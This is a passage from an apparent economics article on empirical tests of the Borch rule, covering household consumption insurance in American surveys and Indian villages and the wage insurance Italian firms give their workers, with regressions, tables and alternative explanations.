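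A lottery also requires trust, because someone who receives the worse of two policies cannot easily tell whether the draw was fair. They would need to know which policies all the other customers received, and even if the proportions were right, the insurer could have saved the better policies for its friends. The robust lottery is less vulnerable to this kind of cheating. Kambhampati and colleagues show that, against the worst set of actions, every contract in the draw gives the principal the same average income, so the principal has no reason to replace the one that comes up.

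## Evidence from wages and household consumption

Economists can't observe marginal utility, so they test the Borch rule through its consequences for what people earn and consume. Most tests study households in a village or a country, which may share risk through gifts, loans and government benefits without signing a contract. Others compare workers' wages with their employers' performance.

### Equal growth in consumption

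Suppose household i consumes yᵢ, and every household has the same constant relative risk aversion, a, so that marginal utility is y⁻ᵃ. If the group shares risk optimally, weighted marginal utilities are equal every year:

kᵢyᵢ⁻ᵃ = m.

The weights kᵢ stay the same from year to year, while m changes with the group's total. Taking logarithms and comparing two years gives

Δln yᵢ = −(1/a)Δln m.

The right-hand side is the same for every household, so consumption grows at the same rate for rich and poor. If a bad monsoon cuts a village's total consumption by 5%, a household whose crop failed and one whose crop did well should both consume 5% less.

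To test this, economists estimate the equation

Δln yᵢ = d + gΔln eᵢ + error,

where eᵢ is the household's own income and d is the growth common to the whole group that year. Under optimal sharing, g is zero. If households simply consume what they earn, g is 1. With exponential utility the same argument applies to amounts instead of growth rates, so everyone's consumption should change by the same number of rupees or dollars.

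The test takes the group's total consumption as given, so it does not matter how the group saves or whether outsiders help it. Townsend (1994) points out in *Risk and Insurance in Village India* that the test also covers every way of sharing risk at once. A study of gifts alone might find few of them and miss that households get through bad years on credit.

### Lost jobs, illness and failed crops

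Mace (1991), in *Full Insurance in the Presence of Aggregate Uncertainty*, regressed changes in American households' consumption on changes in aggregate consumption, household income and employment status. According to Townsend, the results depended on the type of spending, household income mattered, and the regressions explained very little of the variation. Schulhofer-Wohl (2011), in *Heterogeneity and Tests of Risk Sharing*, counts Mace's study among those that did not reject full insurance, but adds that a 1994 article by Nelson overturned the result.

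Income is an awkward variable for this purpose. A couple with a new baby may work more and also spend more, so their income and consumption would rise together even if they were fully insured. Cochrane (1988), in *A Test of Consumption Insurance*, therefore concentrated on events that households do not choose. The data came from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American survey, and covered the growth of food consumption between 1980 and 1983. These are the results for households whose membership did not change:

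| Event | Households affected | Effect on consumption growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary job loss | 76 | −24.0 | 4.8 |
| At least 100 days of illness | 99 | −14.2 | 4.9 |
| Strike | 36 | −9.5 | 8.0 |
| Involuntary move | 49 | +15.6 | 6.8 |

In the published version, *A Simple Test of Consumption Insurance* (1991), Cochrane rejected full insurance for long illness and involuntary job loss, but not for strikes, involuntary moves or spells of unemployment. The strike result is weak evidence of insurance because the 1988 estimate is based on only 36 affected households and is compatible with both no effect and a fall as large as the one after job loss.

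The drop in food spending after job loss may not be entirely due to a failure of insurance, because someone out of work has more time to cook. The Borch rule equates weighted marginal utilities, and these may depend on leisure as well as consumption.

Townsend studied three farming villages in southern India, with about 40 households in each, from 1975 to 1984. The villages suit the test because households face large risks that do not all occur at once. Farmers grow different crops on different soils, and rain can fall on one part of a village and miss another. In one village, the profit from castor, a cash crop, had a standard deviation as large as its average.

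Household consumption depended little on income. After controlling for average village consumption, Townsend found that an extra rupee of total income or crop profit raised a household's consumption by at most 0.14 rupees, with a median estimate of 0.05. Sickness and unemployment had almost no effect on consumption. He statistically rejected the full-insurance model but called it a surprisingly good benchmark.

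The consumption records have a serious gap. In the village of Kanzara, all 40 sampled households reported using cooking oil in 1981, and none did in 1982. When Townsend used only the years from 1976 to 1981, the response of consumption to total income was between 0.08 and 0.14 in the three villages, compared with −0.01 to 0.12 over the full ten years. With these better records, insurance looks worse in two of the three villages, but consumption still responds only slightly to income.

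Landless households in the village of Aurepalle were less well insured than the averages suggest. An extra rupee of income raised their consumption by 0.36 rupees, compared with only 0.04 for farmers. In the other two villages, the gap between the two groups was too small to distinguish from chance. *Consumption Smoothing Across Space*, a later survey of work on the same region, is less favourable than Townsend and concludes that households share the risk to total consumption quite imperfectly, even within groups of the same caste or farm size.

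### When the utility functions are wrong

A rejection may mean that people share risk badly, or that the economist has assumed the wrong utility functions. By Hara's converse theorem, almost any set of shares that rise with the total is optimal for some group of risk-averse people. Equal growth rates are a much stricter requirement, so a test based on them tests both risk sharing and the assumption that everyone has the same constant relative risk aversion.

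Suppose instead that every household needs at least 60 to live on and has logarithmic utility from what it consumes above that. Optimal sharing makes the surplus over 60 grow at the same rate for everyone. If every household's surplus falls by 20%, a household consuming 100 cuts its consumption by 8%, and one consuming 300 cuts it by 16%. If richer households' incomes also fall more in bad years, income will have a positive coefficient in the usual regression, even though the households share risk perfectly.

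Ogaki and Zhang allowed for such minimum needs in their 2001 tests. According to Hara, these tests often did not reject efficient sharing, whereas Townsend's had rejected it. Neither this result nor Friend and Blume's evidence shows how relative risk aversion changes with wealth.

Households may also differ in how much they dislike risk. If household i has relative risk aversion aᵢ, the growth equation becomes

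Δln yᵢ = −(1/aᵢ)Δln m,

and tolerant households take larger cuts in bad years. Schulhofer-Wohl shows that this biases the usual test if tolerant people also choose riskier jobs. Suppose one household has a relative risk aversion of 1 and another has 4. In a recession, optimal sharing reduces their consumption by 4% and 1% respectively. If their incomes fall by 8% and 2%, a regression that treats them as alike gives a g of 0.5, even though neither household's consumption depends on its own income.

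Schulhofer-Wohl tested whether people sort themselves in this way, using a survey that asked older Americans whether they would take a new job with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it by a third. Follow-up questions varied the size of the cut. Of the 4,090 men in the sample, 38% would accept at least one such gamble. These men's past earnings had moved more with the national economy than those of the more cautious men. The difference was small, and it was statistically significant for some measures of the economy but not others.

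Schulhofer-Wohl then estimated the effect of income on food consumption, using the same American survey as Cochrane but for 1974 to 1997:

| Differences allowed between households | Effect on food consumption of 1% more income | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161% | 0.119 to 0.193 |
| Risk aversion | 0.129% | 0.073 to 0.184 |
| Patience | 0.105% | 0.056 to 0.144 |
| Both | 0.092% | 0.005 to 0.115 |

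Patient households plan for their consumption to grow faster. If their incomes also grow faster, the usual regression will show consumption growth rising with income growth, which looks like a lack of insurance even if they are fully insured. In these estimates, allowing for differences in patience changes the result more than allowing for differences in risk aversion, which on its own does not change it significantly.

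Even the last estimate rejects full insurance, though the effect is only about a tenth of what it would be if households did not smooth their consumption at all. A second method, which also allows leisure to affect the value of food, gave an estimate of 0.234 when households were assumed to have the same preferences. When preferences could differ, the estimates ranged from −0.086 to 0.123, and none differed significantly from zero. These estimates are imprecise, so they do not establish that insurance is complete.

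Mazzocco and Saini tested directly whether households differ in their attitudes to risk. Hara reports that in most pairs of households in Mazzocco and Saini's Indian and Pakistani data, one household consumed more than the other at some levels of total village consumption and less at others. Under optimal sharing, this can happen only if the two households have different attitudes to risk.

Allowing for differences in risk tolerance makes the test fairer but less demanding. A household whose consumption falls sharply in bad years now counts as risk-tolerant, when it may simply be badly insured. The test then mainly checks the mutuality principle, that a household's consumption should not depend on its own income once total income is given. It does not check whether each household bears common risk in proportion to its risk tolerance. Schulhofer-Wohl, who had a separate measure of risk tolerance,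 notes that this second prediction remained untested.

### How far firms protect wages

If a firm's owners are risk-neutral and can see how hard employees work, wages should not depend on the firm's results. Guiso, Pistaferri and Schivardi (2005), in *Insurance within the Firm*, tested this by matching the social security records of Italian workers with their employers' accounts for 1982 to 1994. They measured a firm's performance by its value added, which is its sales minus the cost of materials and other purchased inputs. After removing changes common to a region, an industry or the whole country, they separated temporary shocks, such as a machine breakdown, from lasting ones, such as a permanent loss of customers.

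| Shock to the firm's value added | Effect on pay of a 10% fall | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | −0.05% | 0.045 |
| Permanent | −0.69% | 0.25 |

Temporary shocks to a firm's value added have no statistically significant effect on wages, as the fixed-pay result predicts. Lasting shocks have a small effect. A worker on the average salary of about €13,400 would lose about €90 a year if the firm permanently lost a tenth of its value added.

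National wage bargaining could also keep pay steady, even if firms did not intend to insure workers. But Guiso and colleagues point out that Italian firms set part of the wage themselves. In the machinery industry, this part grew from 16% of pay in 1984 to 23% in 1994, so wages could respond to a firm's results, though less than if each firm had set the whole wage.

By one estimate, workers would give up about 9% of their consumption to keep the protection their firms provide rather than have none, but only another €6 a year to make it complete. The second figure is probably too low because the calculation counts only the uncertainty that arises within each year, whereas permanent losses accumulate over a career. The calculation also assumes that workers cannot smooth their consumption in any other way, which pushes the figure up.

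By 2019 economists had repeated the exercise in many Western countries. Guiso and Pistaferri (2019), in *The insurance role of the firm*, conclude from these studies that firms provide a lot of wage insurance, but far from full coverage.

Risk-averse owners could explain part of the gap. Guiso and colleagues cite evidence that American households with stakes in private companies have, on average, almost two-thirds of those holdings in one company they help manage. If wages make up two-thirds of value added, the Italian workers together bear about 5% of a permanent loss. By the slope formula, that share would be optimal if the owners' risk tolerance were about 20 times the workers' combined tolerance. The owners would then also want to pass on some of each temporary loss, unless they could cover it from savings or credit.

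### Telling the explanations apart

Schulhofer-Wohl interprets a positive g as a sign that moving resources between households is costly. In a simple model, g is approximately φ/(φ + a), where φ measures this cost and a is relative risk aversion. The estimate alone does not show whether φ is high or a is low, or why transfers are costly.

Households may also smooth their consumption without sharing any risk. A family with savings can get through one bad harvest alone, but must cut back if its land becomes permanently less productive. Under full insurance, neither event would affect the family's consumption, given the group's total. Santos Monteiro (2008) notes that the traditional test does not distinguish full insurance from saving over a lifetime, and that partial risk sharing often looks the same as an inability to borrow. He proposes examining fast and slow fluctuations separately and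 demonstrates the method on artificial data.

Looking only at year-to-year changes can be misleading. Schulhofer-Wohl gives the example of a household that earns 100, 110, 110 and 120 over four years and, because it knows about the last rise in advance, consumes 100, 110, 115 and 115. Its yearly changes in consumption and income are uncorrelated, yet its consumption rises with its income over the whole period.

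American evidence also suggests that how long a shock lasts matters. Blundell, Pistaferri and Preston (2008), in *Consumption Inequality and Partial Insurance*, found that income inequality and consumption inequality diverged during the 1980s. They attribute this to permanent income shocks becoming more variable at first and temporary ones later. Saving alone could produce this pattern, since it protects households much better against temporary shocks than against permanent ones.

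Saving and borrowing do not seem to fully explain how smooth consumption was in the Indian villages. Interest rates there ranged from 18% to 60%. At those rates, a household that relied only on its own savings and wanted to spread a windfall of 100 rupees evenly over the future could consume at least 15 rupees more each year. Townsend found a median response of only 5 rupees. He also cites a dissertation in which Lim found more smoothing in these villages than a standard model of credit markets could explain.

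Hidden effort would make consumption depend on income even after accounting for the total, because under Holmstrom's condition a good result is rewarded as a sign of hard work. Townsend reports that consumption in models of this kind follows income only slowly, which fits the small positive effects in the villages. Income from labour, crafts and livestock had a larger effect there, with a median of 0.11, than crop profits did. Neighbours can see a drought more easily than how hard someone works, so this too is consistent with hidden effort. But people who work more may also need to eat more, which would produce the same result under full insurance.

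If hidden effort limits how much firms insure their workers, pay should respond to the firm's results most for managers, whose work affects those results most, and least where results are mostly luck. If the risk of bankruptcy limits insurance, pay should respond most in firms that are close to failing, and more to permanent losses than to temporary ones. Guiso and colleagues found that insurance varied between workers and firms in ways that fit the standard models. For ordinary workers, the difference in how pay responds to permanent and temporary shocks favours bankruptcy over hidden effort as the explanation, since one employee among hundreds has little influence on either kind of shock.

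Wages may also move with a firm's performance because workers bargain for a share of its profits. NBER's *Firm-Level Risks, Lifetime Earnings Uncertainty, and Household Savings* suggests that separating permanent from temporary shocks may help distinguish such bargaining from incomplete insurance.

*Limited commitment* means that people can leave an arrangement once it no longer suits them. A worker whose firm is thriving may threaten to quit for a better offer, so the firm has to raise pay. When the firm does badly, the worker cannot make that threat, and the firm can keep pay where it is. Pay should therefore respond more to good news than to bad. If instead the firm cannot keep its promises, pay should respond more to bad news. The Italian study could not test for either pattern because its method estimates the average effects of permanent and temporary shocks without identifying which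 shocks hit a particular firm.
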